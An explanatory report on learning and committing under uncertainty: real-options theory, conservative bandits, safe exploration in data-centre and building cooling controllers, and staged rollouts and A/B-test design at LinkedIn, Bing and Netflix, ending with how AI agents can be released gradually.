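Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) brought these ideas into mainstream economics by comparing opportunities to invest with financial options. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Once the holder uses the option to buy the share, they can no longer wait. A company that can build a plant whenever it likes has a similar option, which it uses up by building.

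If the company will learn the answer just by waiting, the option in the example is worth 50. Building now costs 100 in cash and also gives up that option, so the full cost is 150 for a project worth 115 on average. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, counts the lost option as a sunk cost because the company cannot recover it, just as it cannot recover the money spent on the plant.

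The option to wait can greatly raise the chance of success needed to justify investing now. Suppose that waiting a year reveals whether the investment would succeed but reduces the gain by 10%. If the company invested whenever the average profit was positive, it would build once the chance of success passed 41%. Allowing for the option to wait, it should build at once only if that chance is above 87.5%.

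In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) asked how this option value relates to the quasi-option value of 1974. In the example, both equal 35 because the only benefit of waiting is information. If waiting also saved a year's interest on the 100, that saving would be another reason to delay, but it would not be part of the value of information.

A staged project is a chain of such options, in which each payment buys the right to make the next. *Real Options*, on investment in telecommunications, expresses the total value as a sum:

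expanded net present value = static net present value + value of options from active management

The example project has a static net present value of 15, which is its average profit in today's money if managers never change the plan. The pilot plan is worth 40, so the chance to change course adds 25 after subtracting the pilot's cost.

There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added. Option theory explained both well, and the test rejected the simple net-present-value rule. But copper mines are a favourable case for waiting, because an owner can watch the market without digging. The result therefore gives less support to the argument for trying.

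### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

People who expect to learn more should not always commit less now. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) worked out when they should, by comparing two people who face the same uncertainty today but expect different amounts of information before their next decision.

The case for waiting applies to an all-or-nothing choice like the one in the example. It also applies to a planner who decides each period how much farmland to turn into highways, and who will pave less now if better information is coming. Likewise, a manufacturer who can order machines at a low price today or a higher price later will order fewer today if better information is coming.

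The conclusion can fail for savings, because the prospect of better information about investment returns has two opposing effects. It gives people a reason to save more now, since money they spend cannot be saved later. But better information also makes savings more useful, which reduces the need to save. In Epstein's model, the net effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike proportional swings in what they can spend. The prospect of information leads people to save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1. It makes no difference at 1, which corresponds to the logarithmic utility behind the Kelly rule.

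The most instructive exception for a designer is Epstein's example of a firm that must order its machines early but can hire workers later, once it knows more about the price of its product. Suppose a machine costs 20, labour costs 100, and the output will sell for 200 or 30 with equal chance. Without a forecast, going ahead loses 5 on average, so the firm buys nothing. If a reliable forecast will arrive before it has to hire, the firm can buy the machine and hire only if the price will be 200. Half the time it earns 100 after labour, which leaves an average gain of 30 after paying for the machine. The purchase is irreversible, but without it the firm could not act on good news. Money spent on a pilot is also unrecoverable and can be worth spending for a similar reason.

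Epstein's general test is based on how an extra unit of commitment now changes the value of the best later decision, given what people will then believe. Better information increases the best commitment today if that marginal value is a convex function of their beliefs (one that curves upwards), and reduces it if the function is concave. If the function is neither, better information can increase or reduce the best commitment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that better information discourages irreversible investment in more cases than economists had recognised, particularly where information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. It confirms that this effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another.

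### Rivals who do not wait

A common objection to waiting is that a competitor may take the market in the meantime. In the original example, where a year's wait reveals the answer, the company should still wait unless the chance of losing everything to a rival is above 70%. If it has to run the pilot to find out, the threshold is 50%. Both thresholds are high but fall quickly as the upside grows. If success is worth 2,000, a chance of less than 3% that a rival arrives during the pilot is enough to make an immediate launch better on average. The objection is therefore serious for a system with a very large potential gain, provided the company can afford to lose 70.

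It also assumes that launching first secures the market. If two companies both launch immediately and split the proceeds, a good project is worth 100 to each, which only covers its cost, and a bad one is worth 15, so each company loses 42.5 on average. A rival's launch also shows whether the project works, so if the market has room for a second company, the one that waited can learn this before investing.

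### What makes an action reversible

Reversibility is a matter of degree. A failed project in the example is still worth 30, which leaves a residual loss of 70. Suppose the supplier will buy the equipment back for 80. Committing at once is then worth 40, and the advantage of waiting for a free answer falls from 35 to 10. This advantage is half the residual loss because half of all projects fail. It disappears with a full refund, consistent with the finding in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible investment. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* adds that the option to expand later usually weakens the case for investing now, while the option to sell off capacity strengthens it.

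If the supplier would refund more than 80, a full launch would be better than the pilot, because the company would learn the same thing and its average loss would be less than the pilot's price. The company would still need enough money to cover the full 100 until the refund arrived.

A right to undo something is useful only if the problem appears before the right expires. If the supplier accepts returns for 30 days and the fault takes 60 days to appear, the launch is worth 15 again. A designer can ask for a longer return period or run the riskiest part of the test first. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of customers' trust, may not appear until after any return period has ended.

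Recovery also costs money. If removing the equipment costs 20, a buyback price of 80 yields only 60, and an immediate launch is worth 30. Specialised assets, such as the fishing fleets the OECD mentions, are especially hard to recover because owners cannot readily convert them to other uses. When fish are scarce, every owner wants to sell at once, so the resale price is likely to be lowest when an owner most needs it. An estimate of residual loss based on prices in good times will be too low.

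Many actions can be reversed only if someone else agrees. A bank may have to approve the return of a payment, and a customer may refuse to give up a price that an agent offered by mistake. If the supplier is only 50% likely to honour the buyback at 80, and the equipment is otherwise worth 30, committing at once is worth 27.5, compared with 40 for running the pilot first. A company without access to a pilot should be willing to pay up to 12.5 to make the buyback certain, and should negotiate this before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale.

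## Learning controllers with a performance floor: data-centre cooling

A company that installs a learning controller usually already has a controller that works. In a data centre, engineers have typically written rules that keep the servers cool but waste some energy. A learning controller might waste less, but it has to try new fan speeds to learn what they do, and a bad choice could overheat the servers. One solution is to let it experiment as long as its total performance never falls too far below what the old controller, the baseline, would have achieved.

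### A floor under total reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, worked out how to do this for a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. They imagine a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can never afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue. If the existing design earns μ₀ a round on average, the condition is

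μ(I₁) + μ(I₂) + … + μ(I_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every round t

where μ(I_s) is the average reward of the option used in round s, and α is the share of baseline reward the company will risk, here 10%. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is a reserve that the company can spend on experiments. Li and colleagues' method for software releases starts with a fixed sum to lose, whereas this reserve starts at zero and grows whenever the company uses the baseline.

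Suppose the old design earns $100 a day and a new one might earn nothing. The floor rises by $90 a day, so each day with the old design adds $10 to the reserve. After nine days the company has earned $900. The floor on day ten is also $900, so the company can try the new design that day even if revenue drops to zero. A smaller α delays the first trial:

| Share of baseline reward at risk (α) | Added to the reserve per baseline day | Baseline days before the first trial |
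|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 | 4 |
| 10% | $10 | 9 |
| 5% | $5 | 19 |
| 1% | $1 | 99 |

With α at 1%, a three-month pilot would end before the company had tried anything new.

If the new design earns $60 on day ten, total revenue is $960 and $60 remains in the reserve. The company can then afford another trial after three more days with the old design, compared with nine if the new design had earned nothing. If it could be sure that the new design earns at least $90 a day, the company could run that design every day without drawing on the reserve.

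Real rewards are noisy, so one $60 day proves little. The algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), therefore keeps a pessimistic account. In each round, it takes these steps:

1. For each new option, it calculates the average reward so far and a confidence interval around it, which narrows as trials accumulate.
2. It selects the option with the highest upper bound, because that option could plausibly be the best.
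3. It estimates what the reserve would be after trying that option. It counts baseline rounds at their known value, and every trial of a new option, including this one, at the lower bound for that option.
4. If the estimate is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline for this round.

The algorithm re-evaluates past trials using the latest bounds, so the estimated reserve can also grow as the evidence improves. With probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, total average reward stays above the floor in every round. A variant that must also learn the baseline's average reward performs almost as well.

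The floor has a price, which Wu and colleagues measure as regret, the gap between what the algorithm earns and what it would have earned by always using the best option. Over n rounds with K new options, regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only slowly with n. The term on the left is the usual cost of learning, and the other is the extra cost of the floor. Reducing α from 10% to 1% multiplies that extra cost by ten. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if the floor applies only to the final total. The extra cost can be much smaller when the baseline is already nearly the best option and the others are clearly worse.

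A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the reserve could cover every loss that ordinary learning might cause, and then explore freely. This multiplies the usual loss from learning by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 if α is 10% and the baseline earns half the maximum reward. Conservative UCB is better because it starts exploring as soon as the reserve can cover the possible loss from one trial. In simulations with α at 10%, it eventually did nearly as well as the same algorithm without a floor.

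The floor limits the running total, so a long quiet period allows a large loss later. After 1,000 days with the old design, the company in the example could earn nothing for 111 days without breaking its 10% floor. A designer who also worries about drawdown needs to limit it separately.

Machines add a complication, because each action changes the conditions for the next one. On a website, going back to the old design restores the usual revenue at once. If an experiment has warmed a server room, the old controller first has to spend extra energy cooling it down. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point that in such systems a return to the baseline may not refill the reserve immediately. (Reinforcement learning is the training of a controller through rewards for the results of its actions.)

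### Safe settings and learned resets

A floor on total reward lets good days offset bad ones. That suits revenue, but a month of efficient cooling doesn't make up for an hour that ruins the servers. Safe Bayesian optimisation instead applies the limit to every trial. It starts from settings that engineers know to be safe and widens the range it tries as it learns.

Suppose a fan speed of 80% keeps the air at 24 °C, the limit is 27 °C, and engineers are confident that each percentage point of fan speed changes the temperature by at most half a degree. Speeds down to 74% are then safe to try. If a test at 74% gives 25 °C, the safe range extends to 70%. In practice, a statistical model called a Gaussian process usually replaces the half-degree rule. It predicts the result of an untried setting, with a margin of error that is wider for settings far from those already tested. The algorithm in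 *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) tries a setting only if the pessimistic end of every safety prediction is within its limit. The search can miss a much better setting if every route to it passes through unsafe ones.

Another approach is to make sure the system can get back to where it started. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots with two policies, one to do the task and one to return the robot to its starting state. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards, which in the simplest case is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over instead. A person has to step in only if the reset policy fails repeatedly.

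In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training. It learned somewhat more slowly but eventually performed as well. A simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up performing better, because it spent less time in positions it could not recover from.

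The reset policy is also still learning, so early in training it can allow an action that it cannot undo. Even a successful reset can leave some losses, such as damage to servers that overheated before the room cooled down.

### Google's data centres

Google first used machine learning to advise the people who ran its cooling plants. Evans and Gao (2016) reported the resulting saving in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) let a learning controller directly set the fans and water valves on a large server floor. The floor had dozens of cooling units, each with its own hand-tuned controller.

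The learning controller began with almost no knowledge of the building. For three hours it changed every fan and valve at random every 30 seconds. It kept the settings within a range based on past data, and a limit on the size of each change protected the equipment. It used the results to build a simple linear model of how each unit affected nearby temperatures and air pressures. It then planned ahead with this model, recalculating the plan every 30 seconds.

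Lazic and colleagues also tested how much the random exploration helped. They built one model from a week of the old controllers' records and another from three hours in which the controller always took the action that looked best at the time. Each model controlled the data-centre floor for about a day. On an index of fan power and water use, the controller with the exploration data scored 110, compared with 118 for the model built from records and 140 for the model built without exploration. The ranking was the same at high and low server loads and with warmer and cooler water. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained less information about the effects of other settings than the exploration data did, despite being 56 times as large.

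This is a hidden cost of any performance floor. Running the baseline is safe, but it provides little evidence about the alternatives.

In dollars, the new controller cost 6% less to run than the old ones when both regulated the same temperature, and 9.3% less when it directly controlled the temperature of the air reaching the servers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a 17.9% cost reduction for the trial. That figure matches the index, which Lazic and colleagues say only approximates the true cost. Even if exploration had doubled the cooling bill for three hours, savings of 9% would have covered the extra cost in about a day and a half. But the trial was short, and the old controllers did better when the water was cool and the server load was light. Lazic and colleagues describe no fallback controller and do not estimate how much more the system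 could have saved with wider ranges.

The same year, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) described a system with more protection that ran cooling plants at several Google sites. Every five minutes it predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those it was unsure about and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system checked the chosen action again before carrying it out. If the learning system broke a limit, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state, and operators could return to the old rules at any time.

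Google deliberately kept this system within a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this reduced the energy savings but don't say by how much. They planned to widen the range later. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than past performance at launch and about 30% better nine months later. More training data probably helped, but a comparison with the past cannot separate its effect from the effects of changes in weather or equipment.

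### Two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learning controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. Engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the trial, so it was a demanding baseline. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learning controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex.

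The learning controller could adjust 12 settings. At one site, for instance, it could set the chilled water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) and run one to three cooling towers. It had to obey 59 limits on its actions, which software could enforce with certainty. It also had to obey 24 limits on the results of those actions, such as water temperature, but could only predict whether an action would meet them.

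Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 permitted actions. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each, and the controller treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. It rejected any action for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded a limit. For example, if the limit was 45 °F and the average prediction was 44.2 °F, the action would be allowed with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F but rejected with one of 1 °F. From the remaining actions, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead tried a promising action whose effect was uncertain.

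Trane's controller was the fallback and took over automatically if the learning controller broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learning controller off, and a Trane operator had to turn it back on by hand.

The limits reduced the gains. Building managers had never had to write down all their requirements, and some of the rules they produced conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Other rules blocked efficient actions that Trane's controller was taking. Luo and colleagues found several of these rules by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax them. They also used a hand-written rule to choose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. They did not have time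 to measure how much each restriction reduced the gains.

Both trials took place mainly between the hot and cold seasons. The controller saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, because it has few options when equipment is running near full capacity. Savings over a full year could therefore be smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats the results as two field experiments, which are weaker evidence than a broad, lasting rollout would provide.

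### Newer deployments and safe-exploration tests

More recent projects have mostly avoided live exploration. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that learned in a physics simulator before controlling airflow in one of the company's data-centre regions. In a pilot that began in 2021, it reduced fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and Meta was extending it to other sites.

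In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on existing records, without a simulator or live exploration. Such records had worked less well for Lazic and colleagues. To compensate, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues built physical knowledge into the model, such as which cooling units affect which sensors. They compared their controller with riskier methods on a test rig of 22 servers, because breaking a limit would be unacceptable in a working data centre. Their controller then saved 14–21% of cooling energy in a commercial data centre over 2,000 hours of experiments without breaking a limit. Cooling takes 30–40% of a typical data centre's energy, so the saving is roughly 4–8% of the total.

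The clean record is encouraging but covers only 2,000 hours, less than three months of operation. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, that record is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one every four weeks. It also provides little evidence about rare conditions, such as a heatwave that coincides with a pump failure.

Some evidence supports avoiding unsupervised exploration. In *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025), a controller that learned by trial and error without supervision often severely breached service commitments before it settled on a policy. Broad evidence from real sites is still scarce, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that it has not kept up with the algorithms. NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin a trial in July 2026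 of a system that predicts the temperature of the servers themselves, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

Research on safe exploration has also continued, largely in simulation. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) counts how often a simulated process breaks its limits and checks whether the model's 95% confidence intervals contain the true result 95% of the time. The second check matters because a run can avoid violations by luck even when the intervals are too narrow and the safety calculation is therefore wrong.

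### When the model of safety is wrong

Like Li and colleagues' guarantee for software releases, all these methods depend on assumptions about what can go wrong. In the website example, the company can run one trial after nine baseline days because the worst possible result is zero revenue. If a trial could cause an outage that costs $5,000, the company would need 509 baseline days first. An algorithm that didn't allow for outages would still run the trial on day ten, and could leave the company with a $4,100 loss instead of the $900 the floor required.

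The assumptions about noise can fail too. Most safe optimisation algorithms assume that measurement errors have a constant spread and few extreme values, which is not true of many real systems (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*). Their algorithm also handles errors with more frequent extreme values, but they tested it only on synthetic problems and a simulated robot arm. Computing a full guarantee can also be slow, so *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) relaxes parts of its method to make the calculation easier.

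Equipment also changes over time. In the commercial buildings, dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient and temperature sensors drifted. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which saved energy and still met the limit at the main sensor. This was legitimate as long as the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been warmer than the limit allowed, even though the reading met it.

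Luo and colleagues' safety margin was modest. If the networks' disagreement measured the prediction error exactly and the errors followed a bell curve, an action that barely passed the test would still break the limit about 16% of the time. In practice, the learning controller broke limits about as often as Trane's, partly because some limits were too tight for either to meet.

Wrong assumptions were less dangerous in the cooling trials because the trials had safeguards besides the learned model. Fixed ranges blocked extreme settings whatever the model predicted, and at the commercial buildings a separate, older controller could take over after a mistake. This fallback works because a large building usually warms slowly enough for the older controller to recover. It would give much less protection where a single action does all its damage at once. The fallback also needs a reliable warning,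 so it should not depend on the same sensors as the learning controller.

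## Online experiments: how far to ramp and how many ideas to test

A website can usually go back to its old version within minutes, so online companies limit losses mainly by controlling how many people see a change. They usually start with a canary, giving the change to perhaps 1% of users, picked at random. They compare these users with users of the old version in an A/B test. If nothing looks wrong, they ramp up the change, raising the percentage in steps until everyone has it.

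Software can stop a bad change without waiting for a person. In 2013, Microsoft's search engine Bing was running more than 250 experiments on a typical day. Its system emailed the owner of an experiment that was doing badly and automatically shut down experiments that did more serious damage to key metrics. The algorithm in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) sizes each step of a rollout to keep the loss within a tolerable limit, such as lost trips from no more than 1,000 users. The percentage of users who get the feature can only rise or drop to zero, and the algorithm raises it no higher than 50%.

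A rollback can't bring back users who have already left, so the company still has to decide how many people should see an unproven change, and for how long.

### LinkedIn's SQR framework

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe how LinkedIn tried to balance speed, quality and risk in more than 5,000 experiments a year. Its teams had been choosing their own steps and in 2015 had used over 300 different sequences. An average experiment took four steps of about six days each. Teams spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%, although the larger test is far more informative. If a share q of users has the new version and the rest have the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to

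1 / (q(1 − q))

This is smallest at q = 50%. At 1%, the margin of error is five times as wide.

Staying at a low percentage of users can therefore cost more than ramping up. Suppose a change lowers revenue by 1% among the users who see it, on a site that earns $1 million a day. Two weeks at 10% would lose $14,000 and, in Xu and colleagues' example, still provide too little data to detect the drop. Two days at 50% would lose $10,000 and provide enough.

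SQR divides a release into four phases, and most experiments need only the first two:

1. The team raises the percentage to 50% as quickly as the risk allows, without waiting for proof that the change is good.
2. It stays at 50% for at least a week to measure the benefit, because people who visit on a single day are unusually heavy users.
3. If engineers are worried about the load on servers, they pause briefly on the way to 100%, for example at 75%.
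4. If the effect may change over time, a small group, such as 5% of users, keeps the old version for a month or more.

In the first phase, the risk of moving to a share q is

R(q) = |δ| × r × q

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among the users the feature affects, and r is those users' share of all traffic. The move is tolerable if R(q) is no greater than τ, the most harm to the metric that its owners would accept from any experiment in a day. For example, if a feature reduces clicks by 2% and affects 30% of traffic, R(q) is 0.6% of q. If τ is 0.1%, q can be at most about 17%, so the largest tolerable step on LinkedIn's scale of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% is 10%.

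The formula also sets minimum values for r and q, so that a feature that ruins the site for some people can't pass just because there are very few of them. Suppose the minimums are 10% for r and 5% for q. A feature that halves clicks for 1% of traffic would have a risk of 0.25% even at the first step, well over the limit. Without the minimums, its risk would be 0.005%.

### Why daily checks mislead

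LinkedIn wanted to ramp up as soon as the evidence allowed, which meant checking the results every day. An ordinary significance test assumes a single check at a time fixed in advance. A difference usually counts as real if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if the change had no effect.

Suppose a team tests a change that has no effect, adds the same number of users to the test each day, and stops the first time the p-value falls below 0.05. The measured difference drifts up and down by chance, so each additional check raises the probability of a false positive.

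| Number of checks | Chance of finding a difference that isn't there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

About half of these imaginary differences look like improvements, so the team launches something useless. The other half look like harm.

Sequential tests correct this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. A team that plans ten checks can keep the total false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.011 every time. A more flexible method compares two explanations as the data arrive. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests, and the team fears that the new one fails on 2%. After each request, the team updates the ratio of the results' probability at a 2% failure rate to their probability at 1%. The ratio starts at 1, doubles with each failure and shrinks by about 1% with each success. After 500 requests, it would be about 0.2 with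 five failures and about 29 with twelve.

If the new version really fails only 1% of the time, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its average stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check after every request and roll back if the ratio reaches 20, with no more than a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless version. However, a bad version may take longer to reach this stricter threshold, which would delay the rollback.

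### How SQR decides to move on

SQR uses a test of this second type. For each possible step, it combines the data with the team's prior expectations into a score between 0 and 1 for whether the risk is tolerable. Each day, the algorithm applies these rules:

- If the score for "too risky" is above 0.99 at every step, it advises the team not to ramp up.
- If the score for "tolerable" is above 0.83 at one or more steps, it recommends the largest of them.
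- Otherwise it waits another day. If it has no answer after seven days, it recommends moving up.

These thresholds allow up to a 20% chance of moving up when the risk is too high, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe change. LinkedIn could accept the higher chance of moving up wrongly because it could quickly find and stop bad experiments. A designer whose system takes irreversible actions would need thresholds that make wrongly moving up less likely than wrongly holding back. The prior expectations also matter, because a team that wrongly labels its change low-risk will move up too fast.

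Xu and colleagues replayed the algorithm on 484 past experiments. After one day of data at 5%, it cleared 58% of them to move up, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions. Overall, 71% reached 50%, in a median of 12 days, about half the actual duration. The algorithm may be less safe than these results suggest, because the sample included only experiments that had already spent a week at 50% and so left out disasters that LinkedIn had stopped earlier.

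The algorithm classified the other 29% as too risky to continue. Some of them may have been improvements, because the formula uses the absolute value of δ and so assigns the same risk to a large rise in a metric as to an equally large fall. Xu and colleagues chose this deliberately because they had seen many cases where a rise turned out to be bad. That is a sensible reason to have a person review flagged changes, but a company that automatically abandoned all of them would lose some of its best ideas.

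LinkedIn's limit also applies to each experiment and each day, so it doesn't cap the total. Li and colleagues spread one budget over the whole release, and the designer can save part of it for later stages. This helps when a feature starts badly and engineers improve it during the release. In their simulations of such a feature, a small budget could stop the release before it reached 50%, while saving more for later let the release expand faster once the feature had become useful. The method failed to keep losses within the budget when the feature got steadily worse, because it uses results from earlier stages to estimate the risk of the next one.

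### Many small tests or a few large ones

SQR is a method for deciding how quickly to expand an idea that has already been chosen for testing. A company with hundreds of ideas also has to decide how many to test, and how many users each test should get. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed that the answer depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, very large successes.

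In this model, a company divides a fixed number of users among its ideas. A test with n users measures an idea's effect with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures the variation between users. The company then launches every idea whose expected effect is positive, given the test result and past experience. The average idea is slightly harmful, so the company launches nothing without evidence.

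Suppose the chance that an idea's effect exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α) for large x. A smaller α means a fatter tail. A small test can reliably detect only effects several times larger than its standard error, say kσ/√n. The value of the ideas it finds is therefore proportional to

∫ x · x^(−α−1) dx, from kσ/√n to infinity

which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2). If α is below 3, the first few users are the most valuable, and the company should spread its users over many ideas. If α is above 3, a very small test is almost worthless. The table compares one small test with two tests of half the size.

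| Tail (α) | Value of a half-size test | Value of two half-size tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 95% | 190% |
| 2 | 71% | 141% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 35% | 71% |

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, estimated the tail from 1,466 experiments at Bing. The experiments had about 20 million users on average and lasted about 11 days. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036 percentage points, but the best result was a gain of 1.5%. Engineers valued a gain of 1% at hundreds of millions of dollars.

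The estimate of α for this metric was 1.15, far below the cut-off of 3. At that α, a test with 1 million users captures about 75% of the value of one with 20 million. With the same total number of users, testing 20% more ideas would increase the gain by about 18% if the extra ideas were as good as the others. Bing may have had such ideas, because its offline screening threw out about 20% of proposals in some areas, and a preliminary analysis suggested that the screening predicted test results poorly. Azevedo and colleagues also suggest looking for bolder ideas, which may be worse on average but are more likely to produce an extreme result.

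The tail also affects how to read the results. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, advise discounting small measured gains heavily, since most are luck, and very large ones only a little. If a launch costs nothing, the usual 5% threshold is too strict, and even a result with a p-value of 32% is worth launching. If keeping the feature costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, 5% is too loose, and the p-value should be below 0.85%.

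### When the tails are thin

For thin tails, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give an exact formula and an example. A firm expects an idea to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and can try it in some of its branches. Results vary a lot between branches, with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the firm has 100 branches available and plenty of similar ideas, the formula gives these values:

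| Plan | Total value, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 test of 100 branches | 0.26% |
| 2 tests of 50 | 0.34% |
| 5 tests of 20 | 0.29% |
| 20 tests of 5 | 0.02% |

A test of five branches rarely provides enough evidence to overcome the firm's low expectations and change its decision. The best size is about 37 branches. Thin tails therefore favour concentrating on a few ideas when test subjects are scarce, but they don't justify making each test as large as possible.

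Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion at Netflix in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*. They described the effects in three of its testing programmes with bell curves, which have thin tails, but still recommended many more tests, with fewer users in each and a looser threshold for launching. They assumed that tests cost nothing, and cautioned that the advice is less clear-cut once costs are included. Netflix had a pool of 250 million users, so its tests could be smaller and still be useful.

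### Keeping the upside under a fixed budget

The Bing model leaves out losses during a test because they are usually tiny compared with the gains after a launch, but a designer with a risk budget has to count them. Suppose a bad change loses 5 cents for each user who sees it. One test with 20 million users could lose $1 million. Twenty tests with 1 million users each could lose at most $50,000 per test, and the total would reach $1 million only if all twenty ideas were bad. If the company had twenty equally promising ideas, the Bing estimates imply that the small tests would bring about 15 times the expected gain of the large one.

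When tails are fat, a tight cap on each trial need not sacrifice much upside, as long as the company can run many trials and expand the winners. The cap sacrifices much more if the company spends its small budget on one cautious idea. Building twenty ideas costs more than building one, and the building cost may exceed the money at risk in the tests.

The greater danger comes at launch, when a lucky test result can lead a company to release a harmful change to everyone. SQR's week at 50% helps protect against this because it provides enough data to tell a real success from a fluke. A company can screen many ideas with small tests and run only the promising ones for a week at 50%.

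When most of the gain comes from a few outliers, an automatic alarm that stops any experiment with an unusually large movement in either direction will stop those outliers. A designer could instead limit losses automatically and have a person check large gains for measurement errors before expanding the experiments that produced them.

### What a small test misses

The estimated effects of ideas that pass a trial tend to be too high, especially when the test is small. If the true effect is half the standard error, estimates that reach significance at the one-sided 5% level will overstate it more than fourfold on average. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large replications of published website improvements. All eight effects were substantially smaller than claimed, only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite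 direction. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that rounded shapes had little or no effect on clicks when the tests were large enough. These results don't refute the case for many small tests, but they show that treating the measured gains as accurate can lead to large overestimates.

Slow effects are a more serious problem for the fat-tails argument. Azevedo and colleagues also estimated α for two measures of long-run engagement at Bing and found it was about 4, on the thin-tailed side of the cut-off. Bing's engineers considered these measures more important than short-run metrics, but based most decisions on the short-run metrics because long-run engagement was so hard to move. The advice to run many small tests therefore applies best to short-run metrics, which matter less. An agent that refuses refunds might raise profits in the first week and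 drive customers away over the following year. Comparing its customers with a small group who never receive the agent would eventually reveal this, but long after most customers had dealt with the agent.

The usual analysis also assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect other users. Suppose 1% of the sellers in an online market are given an AI agent that sets their prices, and their sales rise by 10% because they take customers from other sellers. The test shows a large gain, but once every seller has the agent, they may all be back where they started, or worse off after a price war. Testing the agent in whole cities would reveal more of this effect, but a company has far fewer cities than users to compare.

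Some harms appear only when a system is large. A new service may work well at 1% and overload a shared database at 80%, which is why SQR allows for extra steps after 50%. An agent that orders supplies may get good prices until its orders are big enough to raise them. (Very rare harms need much more exposure than these tests provide, as robotaxi trials illustrate.)

### Releasing agents and letting agents experiment

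Companies can release AI agents in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends A/B tests, gradual ramps and shadow mode, in which a new agent receives the same requests as the old one but users see only the old one's answers. Shadow mode exposes customers to almost no risk if the new agent's actions are also switched off. The company can see that the new agent would have offered a refund, but not how the customer would have responded.

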